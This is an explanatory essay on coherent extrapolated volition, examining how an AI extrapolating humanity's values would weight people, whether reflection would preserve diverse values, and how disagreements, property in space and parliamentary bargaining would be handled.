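The commenter doubts that any of these is a strong Schelling point, an option that people settle on without negotiating because it stands out. The commenter argues that if the aim is to avoid conflict, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to fight the arrangement. Equal weight would sharply reduce the influence of almost every AI researcher, investor and regulator, the people best placed to obstruct it.

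Arbital gives contributors to the project a limited special role. The AI would extrapolate their wishes, weighted by contribution, and use the result to approve or reject everyone's CEV. The contributors could veto an outcome they found horrible but couldn't amend it to get more galaxies for themselves.

Weighting by power might do much more for exotic values if, as some people claim, those who hold them have far more influence than average. If one person in a million held such values and had a thousand times the average influence, the group would get about 0.1% of the total weight. With ten thousand times the average, it would get about 1%. But generals, media owners and religious leaders would also gain, and nobody knows whether exotic values are common enough among powerful people to gain weight overall. A small group's influence may matter more in choosing the procedure. If its members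 persuade an AI company to adopt CEV, they will have shaped the future even if each of them then gets only one vote.

The commenter accepts that disputes over weight may hardly matter to people with mundane values, but thinks they matter a great deal to anyone with preferences about the world as a whole.

### Present wealth and the ownership of space

In 2026, a dispute began over whether the wealth people have when superintelligence arrives should determine who owns the stars. It concerned the tradable claims on space in the epilogue to AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the team kept the details of auctioning galaxies out of the main text because they might put off policymakers in Washington.

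*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a simple argument that the rich would stay ahead. AI would do all the work, including founding companies, so nobody could get rich through talent or effort. Everyone would have equally good investment advice and earn the same rate of return. If one person starts with $1 million and another with $1,000, and both fortunes grow a millionfold, the first person is still a thousand times richer.

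*contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* compares tradable claims on space to the vouchers that Russians received for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most people sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled the companies. Equal shares in space could likewise gradually become shares weighted by wealth. The post also warns that people who expect AI to freeze the distribution of wealth will take reckless risks to get rich first and will oppose safety measures that might delay that.

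A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the scenario's announcement, doubts that most people would sell their claims. Each claim would be worth about a ten-billionth of everything humanity could reach, and there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to sell. The scenario also includes a public dividend that reaches $1.6 million per person by 2035, so nobody would have to sell to buy food, whereas many Russians in the 1990s did. People might still trade a remote galaxy for a house by the sea, because land on Earth would remain scarce.

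The same commenter also objects that equal shares would give large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another participant replies that people used to fight wars over religion, and that agreeing to live and let live has worked better than most alternatives. This exchange is awkward for anyone who finds the diversity of human values reassuring, because equal shares would protect utilitarians for the same reason that they would protect people whose plans utilitarians consider a terrible waste.

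Property rights might not survive at all. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. *Dos Capital* also questions why anyone would respect private property on the scale of galaxies. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* replies that companies are building AIs to follow a written specification, not to pursue the moral good so wholeheartedly, and that such an AI might well leave existing property alone.

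*Liberalism Forever* defends keeping property rights by pointing to Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but wrongly concluded that only a radical transition could avert them. Wages have risen enormously since then, and political power is more widely spread. That history is encouraging, but workers could bargain because factories couldn't run without them. If AI does all the work, people without capital will have to rely on political power alone.

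### The case for equal weight

The strongest argument for equal weight is fairness. Baum connects Yudkowsky's refusal to give programmers a larger vote with the common intuition that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Gabriel adds that reasonable people will keep disagreeing about morality, even if someone discovers the moral truth. Building an AI around one moral doctrine would impose it on everyone who wasn't persuaded, and if the technology were powerful, this could become a form of domination. Gabriel therefore prefers to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair.

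Equal weight may also be easy to agree on. In an example on Arbital, Alice asks Carol, Dennis and Evelyn to let the AI follow her extrapolated wishes and not Bob's. They have no reason to agree unless they expect her wishes to be closer to theirs than Bob's are, so they might as well include everyone. This argument is stronger among people of similar power who don't yet know what the AI will conclude, and weaker if Carol could build the AI without the others. The wish to avoid conflict is a reason to give each person enough weight to keep them from fighting, which could mean giving Carol much more than the others.

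The deepest objection is that moral truth doesn't depend on how many people believe it. If total utilitarianism is correct, it is correct even if only one person in a million accepts it. Gabriel himself observes that an AI can't learn what is right just by studying what people do or believe, because they could be mistaken. The objection might be weaker if large groups tended to reach better moral conclusions than individuals, but Baum points out that judging which conclusions are better requires a standard that doesn't come from the group.

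Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of aggregation. Kevin Baum and Marija Slavkovik, in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, distinguish moral aggregation, which combines values or allows for uncertainty about them, from social aggregation, which deals with the plurality of values in a society. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that utilitarianism is true might sensibly give it 30% of the weight in their own decisions. The same person could, without contradiction, think it fair for utilitarians to get a one-millionth share of the vote if they are one-millionth of the population.

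CEV's defenders can hope that if there are good arguments for a rare moral view, extrapolated people will have heard them and many may have come to accept the view. But the same process could persuade the few people who hold the view now to give it up.

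## Whether reflection would preserve the spread of values

Surveys measure people's values before extrapolation, and extrapolation could greatly change how many people hold each value. Suppose 1% of people have exotic values today. After reflection, half of them give those values up, while 2% of everyone else adopts them. The exotic share rises to about 2.5%, and about four-fifths of those people are new holders. Even if all the original holders had given up their exotic values, the share would still be about 2%.

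If the same proportions changed their minds in every further round of reflection, the exotic share would settle at 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.5), or about 3.8%, whether it began at 1% or 60%. With other rates of change, it could end up close to zero or close to 100%. Real people are more stubborn than this, and some would never change their minds, but we can't tell from the number of utilitarians today how many there would be in the end.

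Reflection could affect the spread of values in three broad ways. People might converge on a single outlook, leaving only one type of value to represent. They might diverge, so that today's broad types split into thousands of narrower ones. Or some types might vanish while others spread. The population diversity claim could still hold if people diverged, though each narrow type would have few holders. It fails if either mundane or exotic values disappear altogether.

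### The case for convergence

People may disagree about values less than they seem to. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Good enough evidence would end their dispute. Other disagreements come from mistakes that people recognise as soon as somebody points them out. Scope neglect may sometimes be one. Superintelligent advisers could correct many such mistakes, and might also make progress on moral questions that humans are bad at.

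History also gives some reason to expect people's values to change a lot, though this doesn't mean that everyone's would change in the same direction. The World Values Survey has found that as societies industrialise, "traditional" values tend to give way to "secular-rational" ones. Yudkowsky notes how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and expects that some practice we think harmless will horrify our descendants in the same way. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for* similarly predicts that any utopia designed today would look abhorrent to more enlightened descendants.

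Forethought considers the historical evidence weak. Liberal values may have spread because of who industrialised first and who won the world wars, or because they suited economies that depended on educated workers. People also disagree about what counts as progress. A total utilitarian might regret the trend towards small families, since the United States would have over a billion people if its fertility rate had never dropped below four children per woman.

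Present agreement about health and wealth is also weaker evidence of shared values than it seems, because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both want to cure malaria. Once people can design minds to order, the first might want to create beings in uniform bliss with hardly any preferences to satisfy, and the second might see little value in them.

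Forethought compares moral reflection to a walk. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together, whichever way they go. If their headings differ by one degree, they will be 17 centimetres apart after ten metres but almost two miles apart after a hundred miles. Humanity has done very little moral reflection so far, and that may be the only reason most people's values are still fairly similar.

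Some researchers reject the expectation that values would converge. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) calls it the "Axiom of Rational Convergence" and compares it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace and still get a consistent geometry. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, hold that societies function despite disagreements that argument can't resolve, and cite CEV as an example of the opposite view, that all disagreement is ultimately misunderstanding. That is a little unfair to Yudkowsky, who thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a single unifying moral theory for everyone to find. He wanted the AI to keep options open wherever it couldn't predict what people would decide.

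### If there is a moral truth

Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Their view seems to favour convergence, since people who reason well about the same facts should reach the same answer. Forethought accepts that convergence is more likely if realism is true, but gives an argument for doubting convergence even then.

The argument begins with the claim that the true morality would probably strike most people as very strange, because nothing guarantees that it resembles what humans already want. If internalism is right, sincerely believing that you ought to do something always gives you some motivation to do it. People who suspected that the truth would demand great sacrifices might then prefer not to learn it, much as people avoid being lectured about giving to charity. If externalism is right, a person can believe that they ought to give and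 feel no urge to do so, so everyone could agree about morality and still want different things.

CEV weakens one part of this argument. A person can stay away from a lecture, but under CEV the AI works out what they would want if they had heard it. Staying away would help only if the AI respected their wish to remain ignorant. The externalist half of the argument still holds, because CEV acts on what people want. If a billion extrapolated people accepted that total utilitarianism was true and still preferred to look after their own families, CEV would count that preference.

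The first claim is also open to doubt. If the moral truth were close to common sense, people would have little reason to avoid it and less trouble acting on it. Even if everyone fully agreed about morality, many mundane values would remain as diverse as before. Two mothers can agree on every moral question while each still loves her own child best, and no moral theory determines which football team to support.

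### If there is no moral truth

Anti-realists deny that there are moral facts independent of what people think or want. On the simplest version, one outcome is better than another, relative to you, if and only if you prefer it. People's preferences plainly conflict, partly because each person cares more about avoiding starvation themselves than about others avoiding it. A more sophisticated anti-realist says that what matters is what you would prefer after ideal reflection. On that view, people's values converge only if ideal reflection would lead different people to the same preferences.

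Forethought sees no good reason to expect reflection to lead everyone to the same values. It might do so if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but people who doubt that there are objective moral facts should also doubt that there is such a way. If everyone instead reflects in the way they prefer, they will make different choices from the start about how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value simplicity in a theory, and how far to move from their present values.

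For reflection to lead people to the same values, they would also have to agree on many details. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who have both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible and nothing else. These two still have to decide what happiness is, what kinds of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including countless kinds that no human has ever had. If nothing outside people's preferences makes one experience best, the two are very unlikely to choose the same one.

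It is hard to say how much such a disagreement would matter. Suppose Priya wants to fill galaxies with serene minds and Leo wants to fill them with ecstatic ones. Priya might regard Leo's plan as 95% as good as hers, or as nearly worthless. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* suggests using gambles to measure the difference. If Priya would rather take a 50–50 gamble between her plan and early human extinction than accept Leo's plan for certain, she thinks hers is more than twice as good. The essay describes a view on which only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best possible one. If that view is right, Priya and Leo hold different values in practice, though both would count as utilitarians in a survey.

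The head counts would then need revising. If utilitarians made up 1% of humanity and were divided evenly among a thousand opinions about the best experience, each group would contain only one in 100,000 people. This matters less for Nardo's forecast, because Priya and Leo both want distant galaxies and have little use for the region around Earth. Exotic values in general could therefore survive even if utilitarians were no longer a single group.

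A more troubling possibility is that fewer people would hold exotic values after reflection. MacAskill, one of the best-known longtermists, thinks that if humans, aliens and AIs would all tend to converge on the same values, his own reflective values would probably be strongly concerned with the cosmos. If they wouldn't, he thinks his values would probably be closer to present-day common sense. If other longtermists are like him, the number of people with exotic values after reflection may depend on whether there are values everyone would converge on.

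### Would mundane values become linear?

Nardo suggests several ways reflection could turn mundane values into exotic ones. Someone who takes fundamental physics seriously may notice that it has no special "here" or "now", and that shrines and even persons have blurry boundaries. Someone who spends years talking to AIs may come to care about them, and then care less about whether a mind is made of flesh. People who learned they were already living in a simulation might stop insisting on real atoms.

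It isn't obvious that knowledge has this effect. Physicists have known for a century that the laws of nature are the same everywhere, and many of them are still attached to the places they come from. A person's love of a particular valley doesn't usually rest on a belief that the laws of physics are different there, so learning that they aren't gives the person no reason to give it up. Religious attachments are more vulnerable, because many depend on factual beliefs, such as that a god spoke to a prophet at a certain spot. CEV would extrapolate people who knew whether those beliefs were true, so either the believers or the atheists who disagree with them would change their minds.

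Selfish values can also become linear while staying selfish. Forethought points out that, besides a longer life, a person might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies as people collect stamps, or want ever more shrines to their own image. Nardo adds that people with modest wishes might give an AI an open-ended instruction, such as making as much money as possible, and the AI would then seek distant resources that those people never cared about.

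The behaviour of billionaires suggests that people don't reliably spend a larger share of their wealth on others as they get richer. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But being rich is different from having reflected, and billionaires today can still find things to buy for themselves.

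If mundane values did become linear, people would still hold both types of value, but the two types would compete for the same galaxies. Nardo acknowledges that a future satisfying only people's unreflective mundane values would then violate CEV. The two types might still not compete if exotic values changed just as fast, or if humanity divided up the cosmos before anyone's values changed.

A long delay could also favour some values without anyone changing their mind. People who care about the distant future tend to save more, and they may have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow. Nardo cites Robin Hanson's prediction that competition will eventually select for those who plan furthest ahead. But people can plan far ahead for any goal, including their own pleasure. This selection matters more for a division of resources in the far future than for CEV, which would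 count the people alive at the start.

### People who would refuse

Most people are not looking for a moral theory to replace their present values. Forethought gives the example of buying your partner a birthday present while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, you would no longer think your partner's interests more important than a stranger's. You would probably buy the present anyway. Forethought suspects that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on "the good" senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see their idealised selves as undesirably alien.

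Others might accept reflection within limits. A devout person might want an AI to help her understand her religion better, but only if it never questions the religion itself. Similarly, politicians choose advisers who share their outlook and can tell them how to act on it.

CEV as Yudkowsky described it leaves some room for such conditions, since the AI should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to. But he also considered a version of Fred who refuses to discuss whether the diamond might be in box B, yet would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky called this Fred's wishes "muddled". A believer who refuses to consider that her god might not exist, and who would be devastated to have spent her life on a mistake, may be in the same position. A father who doesn't want to be argued out of loving his children is not, because his wish doesn't depend on a factual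 mistake.

Nardo expects people with mundane values to resist extreme reflection and people with exotic values to welcome it. If so, letting people set their own limits would protect mundane values and leave exotic ones open to revision. People who have reasoned their way into an unusual principle can abandon it after further reasoning. Yudkowsky, for example, once held a form of libertarianism that ruled out even the slightest touch without consent, but he became unsure of it after learning more. But fanatics would have the same right to refuse reflection as loving fathers, so the procedure would preserve some values that most people hope reflection would remove.

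### Which extrapolated self counts

Even a person willing to reflect without limits would not have a single, obvious extrapolated self. In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised four objections to the theory that what is good for you is whatever a fully informed version of you would want for you. A LessWrong post co-written by crazy88 applies them to extrapolating one person's wishes.

One objection is that even a single person has too many voices. A woman's values at 20 differ from her values at 60, and if an AI extrapolated both, the results might conflict about how she should live. Choosing one of them seems arbitrary.

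Sobel also objects that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life may make it impossible to judge another fairly. For example, someone who has spent thirty years in a convent can no longer experience nightclubs as a person who never took vows would. A fully informed self would therefore have to live one life, forget it, live the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel argues that remembering a life may be very different from living it, and that recovering memories of so many lives at once might drive the person insane.

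The post suggests using a parliament to avoid these three problems. The AI would simulate several versions of the same person that had developed along different paths, and let them vote and trade with one another. No version would have to live every life, but none could compare them all. If most possible paths led to madness, randomly chosen members would mostly be mad. A parliament might help the diversity claim, because it could preserve a person's conflicting values, whereas a single extrapolated self would have settled on one.

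Sobel's last objection is that a self who has known far better things might conclude that an ordinary human would be better off dead, as some people think they would be if they suffered severe brain damage. Mundane values are especially at risk, since a vastly improved mind might see no point in parties. A commenter on the post *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* replies that the AI could give the extrapolated self an accurate model of the original person, so that the extrapolated self would know how much joy a small improvement would bring. This would correct the bias, provided the extrapolated self still cares about what the original person enjoys.

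The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay on idealised values Forethought cites, doubts that reflection would always preserve a person's values. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing between tiny machines. This world isn't conscious, and the giant can't explain its appeal, but he insists that making a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The giant may have discovered something precious, or his values may simply have become alien to Carlsmith's. Carlsmith would agree with the giant if he became him, but that doesn't show the giant is right, since a successfully brainwashed man would also agree with his brainwashers. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* expresses the underlying intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life shouldn't be completely alien to that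 person's own.

Carlsmith also worries that the outcome could depend on accidents, such as the order in which a person reads certain books. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Fred, who would probably end up designing different AIs in slightly different histories. Asking people how they want to be idealised doesn't fully solve the problem. Relying on their present opinions would exempt those opinions from the scrutiny applied to all their other values, while relying on their idealised opinions would require someone to have already chosen a way to idealise them. Carlsmith accepts that a person's possible selves might still agree on a lot, and that hardly any of them would want to fill the universe with helium. He concludes that it is best to treat these possible selves as advisers, whom the actual person may overrule.

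An AI carrying out CEV would need a procedure for extrapolating people's values, and the designers' choice of procedure could affect how diverse the extrapolated values were. A few years of better information might leave most of today's religions and ways of life in place, while a million years of reflection might leave none of them, or produce thousands that nobody alive today could understand.

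### Growing up together

Yudkowsky used the phrase "had grown up farther together" to mean that the AI should extrapolate how people would develop while influencing one another, not who you would become if you made all your decisions alone in a padded cell. He hoped that some of this influence would make people nicer. The AI could leave out kinds of influence that people would not want to include, such as trashy television.

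Social life can spread a rare value or destroy it, depending on how people respond to disagreement. Suppose people talk in random pairs, and whenever two of them disagree, one persuades the other. If each side is equally likely to win, neither gains on average. If holders of the rare value won 51% of these arguments, it would almost certainly spread to everyone in time, even if only 8,000 people held it at first.

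Suppose instead that people conform, and that in each round everyone asks three people at random for their view and adopts the majority answer. A view held by 10% of the population falls to 2.8% after one round, 0.2% after two and 0.002% after three. A view held by one person in a million would probably disappear in the first round, however good the arguments for it were.

Real conformity often goes beyond copying to sincere agreement. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which practised polygamy until it came under intense pressure from the US federal government. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and today most Mormons disapprove of the practice. Within a few generations, a belief that people had adopted under pressure became sincere. If an AI simulated people growing up in a society with similar pressures, it could conclude that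 a minority had freely come to agree with everyone else. Yudkowsky himself warned of a version of this danger, in which a selfish majority might ensure that everyone else grew up selfish too.

Removing threats and punishments from the simulation would help, but people might still conform because they wanted to agree. *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* illustrates this with friends who have to meet in Paris but can't contact each other. Most will go to the Eiffel Tower, even if none of them especially likes it, because each expects the others to go there. When everyone is trying to give the same answer, one that is only slightly more popular than the rest can quickly become almost universal. Extrapolated people would have a similar reason to choose the answer they expected from others if they knew that CEV would act on their wishes only to the extent that they agreed. Their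 agreement might then show little more than which answer was easiest to guess.

Whether a minority's values survived reflection would also depend on whom its members grew up with. Five hundred speakers of a rare language can keep it alive for centuries if they live in one valley, where nearly everyone they meet speaks it. If they were scattered across a city of ten million, their grandchildren would probably speak something else. Similarly, if the simulation had people talk with others chosen at random from all of humanity, members of small communities would rarely meet each other, and their shared values would probably fade. Simulating people mostly among their own neighbours would protect those values along with the communities' prejudices, and would give a utilitarian with a good argument fewer chances to persuade others.

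## What coherent extrapolated volition does when people disagree

People would probably still disagree about many things even after centuries of simulated reflection, and Yudkowsky did not want the AI to settle those disagreements by a simple vote. In a remark quoted on LessWrong, he explains that "coherent" is a limit on which extrapolated wishes the AI should act on, not a guarantee that extrapolated wishes will turn out to be coherent.

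### Spread, muddle and distance

In 2004 Yudkowsky named three things that make an extrapolated wish a poor guide to action. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

Spread is unpredictability. The AI may be sure that you will want a banana tomorrow, or it may only be able to give a 30% chance, because your wish depends on random events or on a calculation too long to finish. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse a banana if you got one and complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. It is short for Fred's wish for box B, medium for an answer that would seem obvious to you only after a lengthy education, and long for an answer about galaxies that Fred couldn't understand at all.

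The wish to keep a shrine standing usually shows little spread, muddle or distance, unless it rests on a false belief. Wishes about faraway galaxies do worse. Whether someone ends up wanting serene minds or ecstatic ones might depend on which books they read first, which is an example of spread. A person who wants more happy people but hates the thought of a crowded universe may be muddled. Most people have never considered such questions, so almost any detailed answer would be some distance from their present selves.

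### How a clear minority can block a muddled majority

In the 2004 text, coherence is strong agreement among many people whose wishes on the point have little spread or muddle, with no strong disagreement. It increases as more people agree, feel more strongly, or have a more settled philosophy behind their view, and decreases as more people object, though muddled objections count for less. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference among 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference among 60%.

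Yudkowsky gave no formula for weighing the two sides. If each side's force were its numbers multiplied by how much each member cares, each of the 10% would have to care more than six times as much as each of the 60%. If muddle halved the force of the majority's preference, they would have to care more than three times as much. When the majority's preference is "countered", the AI doesn't act on it, but the 10% don't necessarily get what they want either. Yudkowsky thought that blocking agreement should be easier than creating it.

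These rules favour committed people, such as effective altruists and devout believers, over people with faint or half-formed wishes. This is a problem for the population diversity claim, because the faint exotic wishes of billions of ordinary people looked like better support for it than a few thousand convinced utilitarians. A hundred million people with a slight liking for inhabited galaxies could still have some combined influence, but a few million who firmly wanted the stars left alone might cancel it out.

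Impartial values do have one advantage, which is that they reinforce each other. Yudkowsky observed that the wishes of Israelis and Palestinians who hate each other cancel out, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, add up. Most local attachments don't conflict the way hatreds do, though. One person's love of a valley in Wales and another's love of a valley in Nepal neither cancel nor reinforce each other, and an AI could satisfy both by letting people look after their own valleys.

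### Preventing and steering

CEV, as the 2004 text describes it, needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. The AI needs less consensus to act as the range of futures people want to avoid narrows, but more as the range they want to steer into narrows. Distance, muddle and spread also weaken support for taking an action faster than they weaken support for preventing one.

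Yudkowsky illustrates this with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% probability that our very distant future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive today could follow. This may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

The influence of a rare value therefore depends heavily on whether its holders mainly want to stop something or to build something. Suppose 1% of extrapolated humanity cares above all about suffering and wants to prevent anyone from ever running simulations full of tortured minds. That 1% would probably be enough, because the ban rules out a fairly narrow range of futures, hardly anyone would need much education to see the point, and few people would lose much by it. But suppose the same people also want distant galaxies to stay empty, because any vast population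 would include some misery. They would probably fail, because that would rule out nearly every future in which anyone settles space, and everyone with plans for space would strongly oppose it.

Suppose another 1% are total utilitarians who want to fill every reachable galaxy with the happiest minds possible. This is one specific future among an enormous number, so they would need something close to consensus. Even if most people's distant future selves agreed with them, the AI would treat their plan much as it treats the cheesecake. Total utilitarians would do better at preventing outcomes they oppose. They could help to block human extinction, or a scheme that would wreck the galaxies before anyone had decided what to do with them. That would keep their preferred future possible, but someone would still have to bring it about.

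The rules also favour things that already exist. On the Temple Mount, an AI following them would more readily stop people from demolishing the Al-Aqsa Mosque than approve building the Third Temple. A mundane value attached to an existing place is therefore better protected than an equally mundane and heartfelt hope for a place that doesn't exist yet.

One difficulty is that people can often describe the same wish as wanting to achieve something or wanting to prevent something. Total utilitarians could say that they only want to prevent the galaxies from lying empty. Yudkowsky's test of narrowness partly supports them, since a lifeless cosmos is arguably one narrow possibility, and ruling it out would leave open what should live there. But he didn't explain how to measure narrowness, and people on opposite sides would have good reason to measure it differently.

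### When the AI can't simply leave people alone

Arbital gives an example of how CEV should treat disagreement. Nearly everyone would want not to be eaten by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, so the AI prevents that, but people would not agree about pizza toppings, so the AI leaves those to them.

This works because everyone can have a different pizza. But if one person wants to fill a galaxy with cities and another wants its stars left untouched, they can't both get their way. If the AI leaves galaxies alone, they will go to whoever sends ships first, which is also a way of dividing them. A commenter on Arbital imagines that he will become dictator of the world tomorrow and doesn't want to be a jerk about it. He could divide everything equally among living people or do nothing, and people would have fair objections to either choice. The commenter adds that wishes about how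 the world as a whole should go almost always conflict, because carrying out any of them takes resources. In *The Limits of Consensual Decision*, the political scientist Douglas Rae (1975) argues more generally about government that people can't escape being vulnerable to the authority of others, and that neither unanimity nor a universal right of consent is possible.

Yudkowsky considered an AI that would give each individual their own extrapolated wish, but rejected it as a starting point. The programmers would first have to define what an individual is and how one person's wishes may affect another's. If they got those rules wrong, people acting separately could never change them. A collective procedure could later decide to let everyone go their own way, but separate individuals could not switch back to a collective procedure.

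Arbital suggests a method for cases where people can't each get what they want. If you can bring only one kind of juice for two friends, you look for one they both like. If there isn't one, you pick a kind that one friend likes and the other doesn't much mind, and flip a coin to decide whose preference wins. People could settle how to use a galaxy the same way if they agreed on the method. But if 40% wanted equal shares, 35% wanted an auction and 25% wanted nobody to touch the stars, none of these plans would have much coherence. The outcome would then depend on the default, which the AI's designers will have chosen whether they meant to or not. Even waiting would help one side, because the universe's expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

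Yudkowsky may not have wanted CEV to settle such questions. He guessed that people would want it to give civilisation "emergency first aid" and leave humanity to decide its own future. In that case CEV would not directly give any galaxies to either mundane or exotic values, and whether the diversity claim held would depend on whatever institution made the decision later.

Extrapolated wishes might also fail to cohere about anything. Yudkowsky would then let the AI search briefly for coherence by extrapolating somewhat further or trying one other order of steps. If that failed too, he would have it conclude that humanity doesn't want anything in the relevant sense, and shut down safely. Arbital offers a more optimistic argument that you could at least give starving people pizza with toppings they like. It adds that a definition of extrapolated volition is probably wrong if it implies that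 even this doesn't help them.

### A parliament with a limited number of votes

The later account on Arbital lets strong wishes count in another way, through the parliamentary model. Nick Bostrom proposed this model in *Moral uncertainty* (2009) for one person who doesn't know which moral theory is true. Each theory gets imaginary delegates in a parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. Someone who gave total utilitarianism a 10% chance and egoism 90% might donate part of their income to research on existential risks and otherwise live selfishly.

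In CEV, the delegates would represent people instead of theories, and each person would have the same number of delegates. A delegate who cares a lot about one question can give way on others to win it. Nobody gains by calling every question vital, because it brings no extra votes.

Arbital uses the model to argue that vegans needn't seize control of CEV to protect animals. Suppose 100 delegates must settle two questions. The first is whether people may farm animals, although a superintelligence can make identical meat without them. Ninety-five delegates would gain 1 each if farming stayed legal, and five vegans would lose 200 each. The second is whether to leave the Moon as it is or cover it with cities. The 95 would gain 100 each if it were left alone, while the vegans would slightly prefer cities.

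In an ordinary vote the 95 would win both questions and gain 101 each, so the vegans would have nothing to offer them. To make a deal possible, Bostrom's model has the delegates act as if the parliament settled each question by lottery, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. Without a deal, each of the 95 expects to gain 95% of 101, or about 96. The vegans offer to vote for leaving the Moon alone if everyone else votes to ban farming. This would guarantee each of the 95 a gain of 100, so they accept, and all 100 delegates vote the same way on both questions.

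The deal depends on the majority caring little about real meat. If it were worth more than about 5.3 to each of them, they would refuse. The deal also depends on how many vegans there are. With one vegan in a million instead of five in a hundred, the majority would be almost certain to get its way on the Moon without a deal, so it would agree to the ban only if real meat were worth less than about 0.0001 to each member. Total utilitarians could likewise give up all their influence over Earth in exchange for more say over the galaxies, but if there were only a few thousand of them, anyone who wanted to use the galaxies differently would give them very little in return.

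Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, apply the parliamentary model to a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that counts pigs but not clams, 10% to a view that counts all animals, and 20% to a ban on pork. The first view is the most likely and favours the pie, while the linguine is the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord nevertheless expect the parliament to choose the curry. Few delegates rank it first, but nobody strongly objects to it, and the 10% who care about clams have good reason to bargain hard.

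The delegates believe that drawing lots will settle the matter, but the parliament actually adopts whichever option gets the most votes, so that it never ends up with something almost everyone rejects. Newberry and Ord note that real politicians would see through this, but we can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't know. That is harder in CEV, where extrapolated people are supposed to know everything the AI knows. The designers would have to remove this knowledge, much as the AI in Arbital's proposal would delete any worry that extrapolated people had about the contributors' veto.

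The pretence can also backfire. Suppose 88 delegates are divided equally among eight nearly identical plans, and the other 12 back a plan that the 88 detest. Delegates who believe in the lottery see no point in uniting behind one of the eight, since that wouldn't lower the detested plan's 12% chance. So each of the eight plans gets 11 votes, and the detested plan wins with 12.

Other parts of the model are unfinished. In a comment reprinted in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, Bostrom says that delegates shouldn't engage in blackmail, but that he has no full account of what this excludes and no rule for who sets the agenda. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky also accepts that bargaining from a lottery gives far too much power to people who want to harm others. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion that reprinted Bostrom's comment points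 out that bargaining requires more than one question. If someone on their deathbed has a single decision left, a slightly more probable theory will win even if its preference is trivial and the slightly less probable theory considers the choice a disaster.

Taking questions separately can also give the parliament circular preferences. Suppose a third of the delegates rank three options A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. The parliament would then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Newberry and Ord say that these problems shrink as the parliament considers more decisions together, and disappear if it considers all of them at once. No human could do that for even one life, but a superintelligence might manage it for everyone, so in this respect the model may suit CEV better than it suits Kira.

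### How much agreement is enough?

Suppose an AI could end ageing, but 2% of people believe that death gives life meaning and want nobody to escape it. If the AI acts only on wishes that more than 98% of people share, the other 98% will grow old and die. If it acts on any wish that 98% share, it would also take the homes of the 2%, or kill them, if the 98% wanted that. Raising the threshold reduces the second danger but increases the first.

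The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock make the case for a high threshold in *The Rule of Unanimity*. They imagine many owners with rights to drill into one pool of oil. Each owner loses something when the others drill, and only a rule requiring everyone's consent to any collective decision removes the fear of such losses. But if the owners can't agree on a limit, they will keep drilling at one another's expense.

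In *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, McGann (2004) argues that simple majority rule protects the worst-off minority better than any other system, because it makes bad outcomes easiest to overturn. Among 100 voters, a mistreated group of ten needs 41 allies to change a law by simple majority, but 65 if a change requires 75 votes. This argument is much stronger for a legislature that meets every year than for a superintelligence whose first decisions may be permanent, since the 2% can't look for allies at the next election if the 98% have killed them.

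Yudkowsky's asymmetry handles the example better. Forbidding everyone to live past 100 would rule out an enormous range of futures, so 2% should not be able to insist on it. Killing the 2% is a far more specific act, and their clear objection should be enough to stop it. How long to live is also partly an individual choice, like pizza toppings, since those who want to die can do so without anyone else having to.

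Other cases are less clear-cut. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI granted every infant's extrapolated wish, it might turn babies into strange super-infants who never became adults, because a six-month-old has no wish to grow up. He thought 95% of people might want to prevent this. He asked his critics whether they really objected to a "tyranny of the 95% majority", and a strict libertarian might say yes.

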